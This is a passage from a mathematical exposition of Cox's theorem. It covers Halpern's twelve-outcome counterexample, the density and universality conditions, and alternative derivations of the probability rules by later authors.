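Other recent work weakens the equation instead. An operation is weakly associative if F(F(x,y),x) = F(x,F(y,x)), which is the associativity equation with z = x. Weighted averages satisfy this, although they aren't associative. Janusz Matkowski studied weakly associative operations that also satisfy F(x + z, y + z) = F(x,y) + z. In 2025 he conjectured that if such an operation is continuous, the graph of F(x,0) is a straight line on each side of zero. Tibor Kiss (2026) disproved this in *A Counterexample to Matkowski's Conjecture for Quasi Graph-Additive Functions*. For example, let F(x,y) = y when x is at most y, and F(x,y) = y + h(x − y) when x is greater,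 where h is any continuous function with h(u) between 0 and u. Every such F is weakly associative, but F(x,0) = h(x) for positive x, and h need not be linear.

Weak associativity would be of little help in deriving probability, because every commutative operation satisfies it. Swapping the arguments turns one side of the equation into the other. The average of multiplication and the weakest-link formula, (xy + min(x,y))/2, is therefore weakly associative, although it gives two different values for three hearts in a row. In *Associative Operators and Their Iterated Lifts*, Popa, Rus and Todea (2026) instead extend associativity from operations on numbers to operators that turn functions of one variable into functions of two.

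### The two ends of the scale

Aczél's theorem requires every result of F to be on the scale. On (0, 1], the rule x + y − 1 is continuous and strictly increasing, and both groupings of three numbers give x + y + z − 2. But the rule combines 0.3 and 0.4 into −0.3, which is off the scale. Replacing negative results with 0 gives truncated addition. The theorem thus assumes that two possible propositions never combine into an impossible one, and the logical argument against truncated addition supports this assumption.

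No F that respects logic can be strictly increasing at the bottom value b because, as Halpern notes, F(b,x) = F(x,b) = b for all x. A generator g with a finite value at b would have to satisfy g(b) = g(b) + g(x), so g(x) would be zero for every x.

We can leave b out while solving the equation and put it back afterward. A conjunction is never more plausible than either input, so F(x,y) must approach b as x approaches b. Setting F(b,y) = b therefore keeps F continuous. With w(b) = 0, the product rule then holds on the closed scale [b, t], even though F is strictly increasing only on (b, t].

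### Scales with only a few values

The theorem also excludes scales with finitely many grades. If c lies strictly between b and t, strict increase makes c, c∘c, c∘c∘c and so on an endless decreasing sequence, which a finite scale can't contain. Van Horn complains that Halpern, who wants to allow such scales, never says why anyone would want one. Xiang and colleagues had a practical reason for wanting one. They were building a system to help doctors interpret EEG recordings, and the experts they consulted said they used a few terms such as "likely" and "possibly" rather than numbers.

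They therefore looked for every acceptable conjunction table on n ordered grades. They required the table to be associative, commutative and nondecreasing, with certainty as its identity, and did not allow two possible grades to combine into impossibility. They also required that whenever one grade is at most another, some third grade combines with the higher one to give the lower. Exactly 2^(n−3) tables meet these conditions. Certainty, impossibility and the lowest grade above impossibility each give themselves when combined with themselves. The last does so because the only lower grade is impossibility, which two possible grades cannot produce. Each of the other n − 3 grades may or may not have this property, and these choices fix the whole table. Every table is a finite version of an ordinal sum, made of weakest-link parts and truncated-addition parts.

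With the four grades "certain", "likely", "unlikely" and "impossible", there are two possible tables for F. In one, "likely" combined with "likely" gives "likely", and in the other it gives "unlikely". Five grades allow four tables, and ten allow 128, so the logic of "and" doesn't determine F on a finite scale. Only one negation function is possible for each number of grades, the one that reverses their order.

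On every such scale, learning from evidence can leave more than one possible answer. Take the table in which "likely" and "likely" give "unlikely", and suppose that B is unlikely and "A and B" is unlikely too. A given B could then be certain, likely or unlikely, because all three combine with "unlikely" to give "unlikely". Xiang and colleagues find that with n grades, the possible divisions have an average of (n − 2)/(n + 2) surplus answers each, which rises from 1/3 for four grades to 0.6 for eight and approaches 1 as n grows. They conclude that a finite model may be of very limited use.

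An infinite set of values can also leave F undetermined, even if F is continuous, strictly increasing and associative on the whole scale. Suppose that the only plausibilities are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, as for runs of heads with a fair coin, and that they combine by multiplication. Ordinary multiplication on (0, 1] fits these values, but so does the operation that

w(x) = x × 2^(0.1 sin(2π log₂ x))

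turns into multiplication. This w is continuous and strictly increasing, and because the sine is zero at every power of 1/2, w(x) = x there. Between the powers the two operations differ. Combining 0.75 with itself gives 0.5625 by ordinary multiplication and about 0.515 by the other operation, yet the two agree on every run of heads.

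## Checking that there are enough propositions

When the only plausibilities were 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, many different functions F fitted them, but this mattered little because those plausibilities were already probabilities. With a finite set of propositions, however, it can be impossible to rescale the plausibilities into probabilities, even when F is smooth and strictly increasing and S and G are the ordinary rules for probabilities.

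Aczél's theorem needs the associativity equation to hold on the whole scale of plausibilities, but logic gives it only for triples that occur in chains of propositions. Suppose there are only twelve possible outcomes. The propositions X, C, "B and C" and "A and B and C" are then four sets of outcomes, each inside the one before. Every outcome is in the innermost set, in one of the three rings around it, or outside all four, so there are at most 5^12 such chains, about 244 million. The triples they give are therefore isolated points in a cube, and logic doesn't constrain F between them.

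### Halpern's twelve outcomes

Halpern constructed an example in which this matters. Exactly one of twelve outcomes will occur, and each has a weight:

| Outcomes | Weights | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 | 10^4 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 | 10^8 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 | 10^18 |

The plausibility of one set of outcomes given another is so far an ordinary conditional probability, the share of the second set's weight that falls in the first. For example, outcome 1 given {1, 2} has plausibility 3/5.

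Halpern then changes the weight of outcome 10 from 3 to 3 − δ and that of outcome 11 from 2 to 2 + δ, in units of 10^18, but only when the information leaves outcomes 10, 11 and 12 all possible. Ruling out outcome 12 therefore changes the ratio of the weights of outcomes 10 and 11 from (3 − δ)/(2 + δ) to 3/2, whereas ruling out a third outcome never changes the ratio of two probabilities.

δ is positive, but small enough that the change never reverses the order of two plausibilities. With these weights, δ has to be below about 2.6 × 10^(−19). Otherwise "2 or 10" given {1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12}, whose probability is very slightly above 3/19, would become less plausible than outcome 7 given {7, 8, 9}, whose probability is exactly 3/19.

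Halpern chose the weights so that five plausibilities each occur in two places:

| Plausibility | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| 3/5 | 1 given {1, 2} | 10 given {10, 11} |
| 5/11 | {1, 2} given {1, 2, 3} | 4 given {4, 5} |
| 11/19 | {4, 5} given {4, 5, 6} | {7, 8} given {7, 8, 9} |
| 5/19 | 4 given {4, 5, 6} | {10, 11} given {10, 11, 12} |
| 3/11 | 1 given {1, 2, 3} | 7 given {7, 8} |

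The shift δ affects none of these. The original weights apply given {10, 11}, because that set leaves out outcome 12. Given {10, 11, 12}, outcome 10 loses as much weight as outcome 11 gains, so their total weight doesn't change.

Each group of three outcomes now fixes one value of F:

F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, from outcomes 1, 2 and 3

F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19, from outcomes 4, 5 and 6

F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19, from outcomes 7, 8 and 9

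F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19, from outcomes 10, 11 and 12.

If x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19, then F(F(x,y),z) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19, but F(x,F(y,z)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19. So no function F that fits the plausibilities is associative. This doesn't contradict the logic of "and", because no chain of propositions has these three plausibilities, although the pair (3/5, 5/11) occurs in the first group and the pair (5/11, 11/19) in the second.

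It follows that no rescaling works either. If w turned F into multiplication, then

w(3/19) = w(3/11) × w(11/19) = w(3/5) × w(5/11) × w(11/19) = w(3/5) × w(5/19) = w((3 − δ)/19).

Two different plausibilities would have the same rescaled value, and a strictly increasing function can't do that.

### How much the example concedes

Halpern proves that these plausibilities are otherwise well behaved. The negation function is S(x) = 1 − x, and the disjunction function G is ordinary addition, because under any fixed information the weights add up in the usual way. There is a conjunction function F that is commutative, has derivatives of every order, satisfies F(x,1) = x and F(x,0) = 0, and is strictly increasing as long as neither input is 0. These conditions are stronger than those Cox or the later authors required. The weakest-link formula is not strictly increasing, so this example differs from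 it.

Halpern refutes even a weaker conclusion than the one Cox wanted. He shows that no one-to-one function from [0, 1] onto itself gives the product rule, including functions that are discontinuous or don't preserve order.

A smooth F can fit these numbers because it only has to take prescribed values at the finitely many pairs that occur in chains. Halpern checks that no pair needs two different values and that the values rise when either input rises, so a smooth function can pass through all of them. The checking is manageable because the units differ enormously. In a set that mixes the groups, the heaviest group far outweighs the others, so every plausibility is within 0.002 of one that arises inside a single group, and there are few near-coincidences to examine.

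The derivation that starts from "or" has the same gap. It needs F(x + y, z) = F(x,z) + F(y,z), which makes F multiplication if it holds everywhere. In the fourth group the equation does hold, since

F(3/5, 5/19) + F(2/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 + (2 + δ)/19 = 5/19 = F(1, 5/19).

F(3/5, 5/19) is not the product of 3/5 and 5/19, so Reichenbach's proof fails for a finite set of propositions. Aczél's version avoids this problem because he assumes that plausibilities take every value between b and t.

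The same twelve outcomes are also a counterexample to a theorem about rankings in T. L. Fine's *Theories of Probability* (1973). Fine claimed that, under certain conditions, comparisons such as "A given B is at least as probable as C given D" could be represented by numbers with an associative F. Halpern's argument uses only the order of the plausibilities and the ties between them, so changing the numbers while keeping that order and those ties doesn't remove the counterexample. Halpern cites J. C. Falmagne, who in 1981 found a similar misuse of a functional equation in a model of choice and knew of at least two more in the psychological literature.

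Each plausibility in the example is within 2 × 10^(−20) of a probability. Nobody would reason this way, and nobody could detect it in someone who did. As a rival to probability, the example is therefore much less interesting than the weakest-link formula, but it is important because it shows that a step in the proof is invalid. Halpern conjectures that anything satisfying Cox's assumptions must be close, in some sense yet to be made precise, to something isomorphic to probability. Without a proof of this conjecture, we can't say how far from probability other examples might be.

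### The density condition

The logician J. B. Paris had noticed the problem a few years earlier. In *The Uncertain Reasoner's Companion* (1994), Paris remarked that Cox's proof is "not, perhaps, as rigorous as some pedants might prefer", and gave a rigorous proof that uses an additional assumption, the density condition. It requires that for any three numbers α, β and γ from 0 to 1, and any margin of error, however small, there are four sets A, B, C and D, each contained in the one before, such that the plausibility of B given A is within that margin of γ, that of C given B is within it of β, and that of D given C is within it of α.

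For example, ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally plausible sequences. To approximate the triple (0.9, 0.5, 0.3), we can take a set of 307 sequences, a set of 153 within it, and a set of 138 within that. The three plausibilities are then 138/153, 153/307 and 307/1024, all within 0.002 of the target. With no limit on the number of tosses, we can get as close as we like to any triple. This works even though the plausibilities are all fractions and so don't fill the scale.

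Given density, the continuity of F extends the associativity equation to all triples. The difference F(F(x,y),z) − F(x,F(y,z)) is zero at every triple that occurs in a chain, and it is continuous because F is. Every other triple is a limit of triples that occur, so the difference is zero there too. This step needs both density and continuity. The F of the twelve outcomes is smooth, but the triples that occur have large gaps between them, so continuity doesn't extend the equation to the triples in between.

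Paris needs density again for negation, because the two equations for S also come from propositions and so hold at first only for the values that propositions have. In full, Paris assumes that plausibilities run from 0 for impossibility to 1 for certainty, that S is decreasing, that F is continuous and strictly increasing except at 0, and that density holds. In Halpern's opinion, this was the only correct and rigorous proof available in 1999. Its serious drawback is that no finite set of outcomes satisfies the density condition. Halpern says that Paris did not find the condition very appealing, and he agrees.

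It is less clear whether Aczél's assumption guarantees enough propositions. Aczél required plausibilities to take all values between b and t, which Halpern says can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, every value is the plausibility of some proposition given some information, but three given values may never occur together in one chain. On the stronger reading, for any information and any value, some proposition has that value given that information. This is enough for the associativity of F, because we can choose C with plausibility z, then B with plausibility y given C, then A with plausibility x given both. But Aczél's own proof needs the associativity of G, which requires mutually exclusive propositions. Halpern thinks it plausible, but not obvious, that the stronger reading guarantees these too.

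Halpern reports that Aczél acknowledged the difficulty in a private communication in 1996, and points to a 1975 book by Aczél and Z. Daróczy that uses a different assumption, nonatomicity. This assumption requires that there be no atoms. An atom is a possible proposition that we can't divide into less plausible ones that are still possible. "The die shows six" is an atom if we consider only which face comes up. Nonatomicity is stronger than density, so it closes the gap, but like density, it requires infinitely many propositions.

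### What Cox had assumed

Halpern first published the example in 1996, as a counterexample to Cox's theorem. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, replied that Cox had made the assumption that rules it out. Snow (1999), in *Cox's Theorem*, a message to a mailing list, located the assumption on page 6 of the 1946 article, immediately after the associativity equation, where Cox requires F to satisfy the equation for all values of x, y and z.

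In May, Halpern (1999) wrote in *Re: Cox's Theorem* that he was "embarrassed to admit that Paul is quite right", but he maintained that this changed neither the technical results nor their interpretation.

Snow's reply shows that Cox's 1946 argument is valid, since the twelve outcomes violate one of its premises. The reply doesn't defend later versions of the theorem that omit this premise. Halpern lists versions by David Heckerman, by Eric Horvitz, Heckerman and Curtis Langlotz, and by Romas Aleliunas that fail for this reason, and notes that Jaynes and Tribus didn't check the point either. Cox's own later work is harder to classify. In his 1961 book, he derives the equation from propositions and then differentiates it as though x, y and z could vary freely. In a 1978 paper, he no longer states the premise explicitly. Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, explains that the premise had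 become superfluous by then, because Cox now regarded the rules of probability as relationships between variables and had made clear what values the variables could take.

In an addendum published later in 1999, Halpern argues that Cox's assumption makes the theorem less attractive. Cox's own proof shows that any associative F with continuous second derivatives is multiplication on another scale, which is a fact about functions, not about belief. Anyone who assumes that plausibilities combine through such an F has therefore assumed most of what the theorem was meant to prove. This is a fair complaint about the 1946 argument, which was supposed to derive the rule from the meaning of "and". That meaning doesn't constrain F at numbers that are not the plausibility of any proposition.

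### Halpern's repairs

Halpern gives three sets of assumptions that do work.

The first approach follows Cox and assumes, instead of density, that F is associative everywhere and that S satisfies both negation equations everywhere. The theorem then covers finite sets of outcomes, but the assumptions have little justification. In the example, they require F(3/5, 5/19) to equal F(3/11, 11/19) although no chain of propositions connects the two. Halpern also doubts that the associativity of F alone would be enough, so the equations for S are listed separately.

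The second repair adds propositions. We imagine that, besides the events we care about, there is an unlimited supply of irrelevant ones, such as tosses of a fair coin, and that we can extend our plausibilities to all of them without breaking any of the conditions. The statistician L. J. Savage used a similar device to justify an axiom about preference. If such an extension exists, the original plausibilities are isomorphic to probability. The plausibilities for the twelve outcomes are not, so we can't extend them to the coin tosses and keep a single continuous F. Halpern objects that this repair requires us to hold opinions on events we never wanted to consider.

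The third repair uses many sets of outcomes, each of which may be finite. It assumes that the same F and S apply to all of them, and that the triples from all the sets taken together are dense. Halpern thinks this is perhaps the most reasonable way to recover the theorem, and finds the idea implicit in Jaynes, who insisted on starting with finite sets and reaching infinite ones only as limits.

A single urn shows how effective the third repair is. The urn holds 3 red, 2 blue, 6 green and 8 white balls, and we draw one. The plausibility that it isn't white is 11/19. If it isn't white, the plausibility that it is red or blue is 5/11, and if it is red or blue, the plausibility that it is red is 3/5. These three values form the triple that was missing among the twelve outcomes. If the F of the example also applies to the urn, then drawing a red ball has plausibility (3 − δ)/19 when we group the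 propositions one way and 3/19 when we group them the other way. So no single rule can combine both the strange plausibilities about the twelve outcomes and the usual ones about this urn.

A single urn rules out only one counterexample, so to prove the theorem we need infinitely many urns, and F must be the same for all of them. We discussed this second requirement earlier, when we asked whether the rule for "and" might differ between medicine and horse races. It is justified if a plausibility of 1/2 should express the same strength of belief whatever the subject, which Halpern grants is reasonable to expect.

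Halpern also considers conditions under which the theorem might hold for a single finite set. The computer scientist Nir Friedman conjectured that it holds if essentially all the plausibilities are different. Even if this is true, this condition excludes a fair die, since its six faces are equally plausible.

### Van Horn's universality requirement

Van Horn turned the idea behind the third repair into an axiom called universality. It requires a set of permitted plausibilities that is dense in the scale, so that some permitted value lies between any two numbers on the scale. For any three permitted values y₁, y₂ and y₃, there must also be a state of information X and three elementary propositions A₁, A₂ and A₃ for which (A₁|X) = y₁, (A₂|A₁,X) = y₂ and (A₃|A₂,A₁,X) = y₃.

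We require this because we want a logic that works for any subject, as ordinary deductive logic does. Such a logic should at least handle three unrelated propositions with any plausibilities. Learning one of them doesn't change the plausibility of another, so we can choose the three values separately. Van Horn asks for slightly less, because he allows some values to be ruled out. A system could use only rational numbers, for example, but it couldn't exclude a whole interval.

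Cox required the equation to hold at every triple, and universality justifies that requirement. The permitted triples all belong to actual propositions, so the equation holds there by logic, and continuity extends it to all other triples. This answers the complaint that the assumption concerns numbers that nobody uses.

Halpern also objects that many of the domains people work with, especially in artificial intelligence, are finite, and a theorem that requires infinitely many propositions doesn't apply to them. The first of Van Horn's two replies is that a logic for only one domain is of little value. Mathematics would have progressed slowly if each new field had required new rules of logic. This is a good reason for wanting a universal system, but it doesn't show that someone with a single finite problem is wrong to use a rule that works only there.

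The second reply is better. We usually write the plausibility of A given B as though it depended only on the two propositions, but it also depends on the background information X. Even with finitely many propositions, there can be infinitely many states of information about them, and hence infinitely many plausibilities. To make the set of plausibilities finite, we would have to limit the possible states of information too.

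Van Horn adapts an example of Snow's to illustrate this. Let B be the proposition that a point lies on the vertical leg of a right triangle, and suppose we know only the triangle's width and height, and that the point is somewhere on the perimeter. According to Van Horn, the plausibility of B should rise smoothly from near b to near t as the triangle becomes taller relative to its width. But if equal lengths of the perimeter are equally plausible, it can't get near t, because the hypotenuse is always longer than the vertical leg and B is therefore always less plausible than its negation. The example works if we know instead that the point is on one of the two legs. The probability of B is then the height divided by the sum of the height and the width, which takes every value between 0 and 1 as the triangle's proportions vary.

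With three such triangles and a point on each, there are three yes-or-no questions and only eight combinations of answers. Yet by varying the shapes of the triangles, we can give the three propositions any plausibilities we like, so a domain with eight outcomes can satisfy universality. Paris's density condition fails in every finite domain because it holds the information X fixed and covers only what we might learn within it.

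Snow, whom Van Horn quotes, also argues that some plausibilities come from the world, not from the believer. For example, the plausibility of the single proposition that a radioactive atom will decay within a year depends on the atom's half-life. If measurement gives a half-life of ten years, the probability is about 0.067, and if it gives five years, about 0.13. Before the measurement, we can't tell which value we will need. A believer can adopt the value the measurement gives without being able to feel the difference between 0.067 and 0.068.

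The same reasoning applies to the twelve outcomes. Different information might give the first four the weights 3, 2, 6 and 8 and exclude the rest. Then the missing triple occurs, as it does with the urn, and the example's F gives two values for the same proposition. To keep the example, one has to say either that nobody could ever have that information or that a different F would apply if they did.

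The second option is not absurd, because the derivation of the associativity equation only needed F to stay the same when we learned C. Universality adds the premise that F is the same for any two states of information, even if neither comes from adding something to the other, such as knowing that a triangle is three inches wide and knowing that it is four. Still, it is hard to think of a reason why the rule for "and" should depend on the width of a triangle.

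So Halpern's objection holds only for a person who applies the rule to one finite set of propositions, with one fixed body of background information, and will never use it for anything else. The existence of F constrains this person only weakly. A table of plausibilities conflicts with F only if the same pair of inputs occurs twice with different results, or if the results fail to rise with the inputs, and a small table has few places where either could happen. Cox's argument is strong only when someone uses the rule repeatedly in different situations.

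Halpern's remaining objection is that all these versions of the theorem rule out degrees of belief with only finitely many gradations. They do, and even without density, strict increase excludes a scale of a few grades on which any two can be combined. Anyone who wants to keep such a scale therefore has to reject strict increase.

Other proofs do not assume density. S. Arnborg and G. Sjödin assume instead that we can refine finite domains in certain ways, and *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) replaces density with another axiom. Snow's *Associativity and normative credal probability* (2002) assembles a discrete counterpart of the theorem from results known since 1959. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) does not even assume anything about how the plausibility of a conjunction depends on its parts.

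## Deriving probability without the density condition

The density condition ensures that there are plausibilities close to every point of the scale and that any three of them can be combined through a chain of propositions. Some proofs obtain both by adding imagined propositions to the original ones. Others need neither because they never use the associativity equation.

### Repeating an event

Alexander Terenin and David Draper, in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, wanted a theorem that covers a pair of dice as well as infinite spaces. In place of density they assume consistency under extension. If an experiment satisfies their other axioms, then so does the same experiment performed twice, with

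(A first, B second | C first, D second) = F((A|C), (B|D)).

If we replace C with A, the right-hand side becomes F(t,(B|D)), which is (B|D). Learning the first result therefore never changes the plausibility of the second. Two tosses of one coin with an unknown bias don't behave like this, because a head on the first toss makes a head on the second more plausible. We have to imagine a second coin whose bias is just as unknown and unrelated to the first coin's.

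Performing the experiment three times is enough to exclude Halpern's twelve-outcome example. Suppose we know that the first result is 1 or 2, the second is 1, 2 or 3, and the third is 4, 5 or 6, and we want the plausibility that the first is 1, the second is 1 or 2, and the third is 4 or 5. The three parts have plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. This triple did not occur in the twelve outcomes alone, and the two ways of grouping it give different results, as they did for the urn with four colours.

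Repetition also supplies values close to every point of the scale, provided that F is continuous and strictly increasing. Two rolls of a fair die both give a six with probability 1/36. If we repeat this pair of rolls, the probability of never getting two sixes falls through the powers of 35/36, and consecutive powers are less than 1/36 apart. With groups of three rolls the gaps are below 1/216, and longer groups make them as small as we like. The same argument works on an unknown scale. As we repeat an uncertain event, the plausibility that it happens every time approaches b, so the plausibility of the negation approaches t, and combining a value with one close to t changes it only slightly. Since F is continuous, the associativity equation holds on the whole scale, and Aczél's theorem applies.

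The weak point is the proviso about F. Terenin and Draper derive continuity and strict increase from another axiom, sequential continuity, which says that if a sequence of propositions grows towards A, each implying the next, then their plausibilities rise to that of A. On a finite space, a growing sequence of sets eventually stops growing, so the axiom requires only that a proposition be at least as plausible as anything that implies it.

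In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, Van Horn describes a rule that gives a proposition the value 1 if the information implies it, 0 if the information rules it out, and 1/2 otherwise. For a pair of dice, this rule satisfies all five of Terenin and Draper's axioms, with F(1/2,1/2) = 1/2 and a negation function that leaves 1/2 unchanged. But the rule is not isomorphic to probability, because "six" and "five or six" both get 1/2, and repeating the rolls produces no new values. So for dice, repetition can replace the density condition, but we still have to assume, as Paris did, that F is continuous and strictly increasing, because sequential continuity doesn't guarantee this.

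Sequential continuity is a stronger condition on infinite spaces. Suppose a die is rolled until it shows a six, and the outcome is the number of rolls. The propositions "at most one roll", "at most two rolls" and so on increase to a certainty, so sequential continuity requires their plausibilities to rise to 1, but the rule gives each of them 1/2.

### Finite and countable additivity

The sum rule gives finite additivity: if finitely many propositions exclude each other, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Kolmogorov's axioms also require countable additivity, which extends this to infinite lists of propositions and doesn't follow from finite additivity. Suppose someone thinks of a positive whole number and we have no reason to favour any. We can give each number probability 0, the even numbers 1/2, and the set of all numbers 1 without breaking finite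 additivity. This violates countable additivity, because the zeros add up to 0, not 1.

Sequential continuity extends finite additivity to countable additivity. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, ... be mutually exclusive propositions, and let Uₙ be the proposition that one of the first n is true. By finite additivity, p(Uₙ|X) is the sum of the first n probabilities. The Uₙ increase to the proposition that one of the Aᵢ is true, so by sequential continuity the probability of that proposition given X is the limit of the sums.

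Terenin and Draper argue that if a proof needs some form of continuity anyway, choosing this form doesn't seem restrictive. But continuity of F doesn't imply countable additivity. The whole-number example is compatible with the product rule, where F is ordinary multiplication and therefore smooth, yet it isn't countably additive. Someone who thinks we can be evenly uncertain about all the whole numbers has a reason to accept continuity of F and reject Terenin and Draper's form. They acknowledge that the corresponding axiom in Bruno de Finetti's theory of probability, which starts from fair betting prices, has long been controversial. They also note that the theorem gives essentially no information about conditioning on propositions of probability zero.

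### Splitting propositions

Arnborg and Sjödin's principle of refinability lets us split a proposition into finer cases, using plausibilities that already occur elsewhere, without changing the existing plausibilities. They combine it with information independence, which means that learning one proposition doesn't change the plausibility of another. In *On the foundations of Bayesianism* (2001), they show that every finite model that can't be rescaled to probability violates refinability.

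In the example with twelve outcomes, the proposition "7 or 8" has plausibility 11/19 given {7, 8, 9}. Splitting it by a further event that has plausibility 5/11 if the outcome is 7 or 8, then splitting that case by an event with plausibility 3/5, produces the same triple inside the original model. The two groupings therefore disagree again, which violates associativity.

Refinability requires less of a believer than density does, since it's always possible to toss a coin after a die has landed. It is a condition on how a model can be extended, so the model itself can stay finite. For infinite models, Arnborg and Sjödin need a further condition, separability, so that plausibilities can be rescaled to ordinary probabilities. Terenin and Draper describe refinability as similar to density but philosophically more natural in certain settings.

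In *Scaled Boolean Algebras* (2002), Hardy separates the mathematics from the question of why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, and returns to that question only in the last section. The proof assumes that plausibilities have a linear order, so we can rank any two. It also assumes dividedness, which concerns splitting propositions into smaller ones, and an Archimedean condition, which excludes values so small that no number of copies adds up to a larger one.

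### Counting copies

In *Foundations of Inference* (2010), Knuth and Skilling begin with "or", as Aczél did in his 1966 book, but they do not assume continuity. They assume that the disjunction function G is associative and strictly increasing, then build the scale by adding one exclusive possibility at a time.

We start with equally plausible possibilities and call each one a copy of a. Because G is strictly increasing, each added copy increases the plausibility. We can rescale plausibilities in any way that preserves their order, so we can give r copies the value r.

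We next measure a possibility d of a different plausibility by counting copies, much as Craigen and Páles measured the points of an interval. If three copies of d are exactly as plausible as five copies of a, then d gets the value 5/3. If no number of copies matches exactly, the comparisons still place d's value between fractions. These bounds never conflict, because a comparison stays the same when we multiply the number of copies on both sides by the same factor. In Knuth and Skilling's example, a new possibility is added to three others with values 1, √2 and √3. Comparisons with up to ten copies place its value between 2.2360 and 2.2372, and comparisons with up to a thousand copies fix it at √5 to ten decimal places.

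On this scale G is addition. The derivation did not use continuity, and Knuth and Skilling show that a rescaling need not be continuous. For example, 5 3/8 is 101.011 in binary, and the same digits in base three give 10 4/27. Relabelling all values this way keeps their order but makes the scale discontinuous, and we can still add by converting back to binary.

The proof uses two assumptions that aren't on the list of axioms. One is Archimedean. Knuth and Skilling assume that copies of d eventually outweigh any number of copies of a, since otherwise d would never have a measurable effect, and that a single d doesn't outweigh everything else. A commenter in a forum discussion also titled *Foundations of Inference* correctly objects that the axioms alone don't imply this, and describes an addition in which no number of copies of 0.1 reaches 1. The belief in miracles is another counterexample,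 since its operation is strictly increasing and associative but has no generator.

The other assumption is an unlimited supply of copies, and this matters for finite problems. Suppose that exactly one of five causes A, B, C, D and E is at work, and that someone makes four judgements:

- "A or C" is less plausible than D.
- "A or D" is less plausible than "B or C".
- "C or D" is less plausible than "A or E".
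- "B or E" is less plausible than "A, C or D".

No probabilities fit these judgements, because the left-hand sides and the right-hand sides both contain A, C and D twice each and B and E once, so their probabilities have the same total. Yet in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that a ranking of all 32 propositions about five such causes can contain judgements like these even if adding the same exclusive alternative to two propositions never reverses their order. If we number the propositions by rank, there is a G that is strictly increasing and associative wherever there are exclusive propositions for it to combine. With copies of the causes, we could combine all the left-hand sides and find them less plausible than the combined right-hand sides, which is a contradiction because the two collections are identical. So Knuth and Skilling's axioms cover a pair of dice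 only if we can also imagine as many further possibilities, matching the outcomes in plausibility, as the proof requires.

They obtain the product rule from a second use of associativity. If x implies y and y implies z, then (x|z) depends on (x|y) and (y|z), and longer chains can be grouped in either way. So there is a scale on which chaining is addition, but the rule for "or" has already fixed the scale of p. Let Ψ convert the chaining scale to the p scale. If two values on the p scale sum to a third, they must still do so after all three are shifted by the same amount on the chaining scale.

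If a proposition is divided into two equal halves, the whole lies some distance a above each half on the chaining scale, so moving up by a always doubles p. If it is instead divided so that the two parts lie at distances b and 2b below the whole, moving up by b must multiply p by the golden ratio, about 1.618, because this is the positive number q for which 1/q + 1/q² = 1. No power of 2 is a power of the golden ratio, so combinations of the two moves come as close as we like to a move of any length. It follows that Ψ is exponential and that chaining multiplies probabilities. *Cost-Based Intuitionist Probabilities on Spaces of Graphs, Hypergraphs and Theorems* (2017) calls this treatment much more elegant than Cox's, but notes that the proof still centers on functional equations for real numbers.

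### Giving quantities a plausible value

Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, have a proof that takes a few lines and uses no associativity, continuity or density. They assign a plausible value PV(x|e) to any unknown number x given information e, and not only to propositions. A proposition counts as a number that is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Two axioms carry most of the weight:

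- Strong rescaling: PV(ax + b|e) = a × PV(x|e) + b for all real numbers a and b.
- The Cox axiom: for fixed c and e, PV(xc|e) depends only on PV(x|c,e).

Since "not A" is the number 1 − A, strong rescaling gives the sum rule. For the product rule, let r be the plausible value of x given c and e. The constant r has the same plausible value, so PV(xc|e) = PV(rc|e) by the Cox axiom. This equals r × PV(c|e) by strong rescaling.

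In the urn with three red balls and two white ones, if the first ball drawn is red, the plausibility that the second is red is 1/2. A prize of 1 if both balls are red is therefore worth as much as a prize of 1/2 if the first is red, which is worth half of 3/5, or 3/10.

Strong rescaling contains a large part of the conclusion, because it assumes the sum rule and fixes the scale. Cox's theorem allows someone to report the squares of probabilities, but that gives heads and tails 1/4 each for a fair coin, which violates the axiom. The axiom is also doubtful if we read plausibilities as prices. A cautious person might pay 40 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if a coin lands heads, and 40 for one that pays 100 if it lands tails. Given the first price, strong rescaling would make the second ticket worth 60, even though this person finds heads and tails equally plausible.

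Knuth and Skilling accordingly list Dupré and Tipler among those who assume additive or multiplicative behaviour from the start. Dupré and Tipler consider the proof trivial, "as it should be". That is reasonable for anyone who already thinks in terms of expected values, but the axiom itself is in dispute for someone who asks why belief should be measured that way.

One assumption is weaker than Cox's, because the function in the Cox axiom may be different for every c and e. Medicine and horse races could therefore begin with different rules for "and". Strong rescaling then turns all these functions into multiplication. The proof needs no further propositions, and it excludes Halpern's example directly, because given {10, 11, 12}, outcome 10 must have exactly the value 3/5 × 5/19 = 3/19, not (3 − δ)/19.

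### Counting possible worlds

Van Horn's 2017 proof has no conjunction function at all, and doesn't assume that plausibilities are real numbers. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, all the information X is itself a statement built from simple propositions with "and", "or" and "not". There are four requirements:

- R1: logically equivalent information, and propositions that are equivalent given it, have the same plausibilities.
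- R2: introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation changes no plausibility that doesn't mention it.
- R3: adding irrelevant information changes nothing.
- R4: if X makes A imply B but not B imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

Suppose all we know is "a or b". There are three possible worlds: both are true, only a is true, or only b is true. By R2 we may name these worlds t₁, t₂ and t₃, and by R1 we may replace a by "t₁ or t₂". We now know that exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true, and we have definitions of a and b, which we may drop by R2. So a, given "a or b", is as plausible as "one of the first two is true", given only that exactly one of any three statements is true. The same procedure reduces every question to how plausible it is that the true world is one of m out of n possible worlds.

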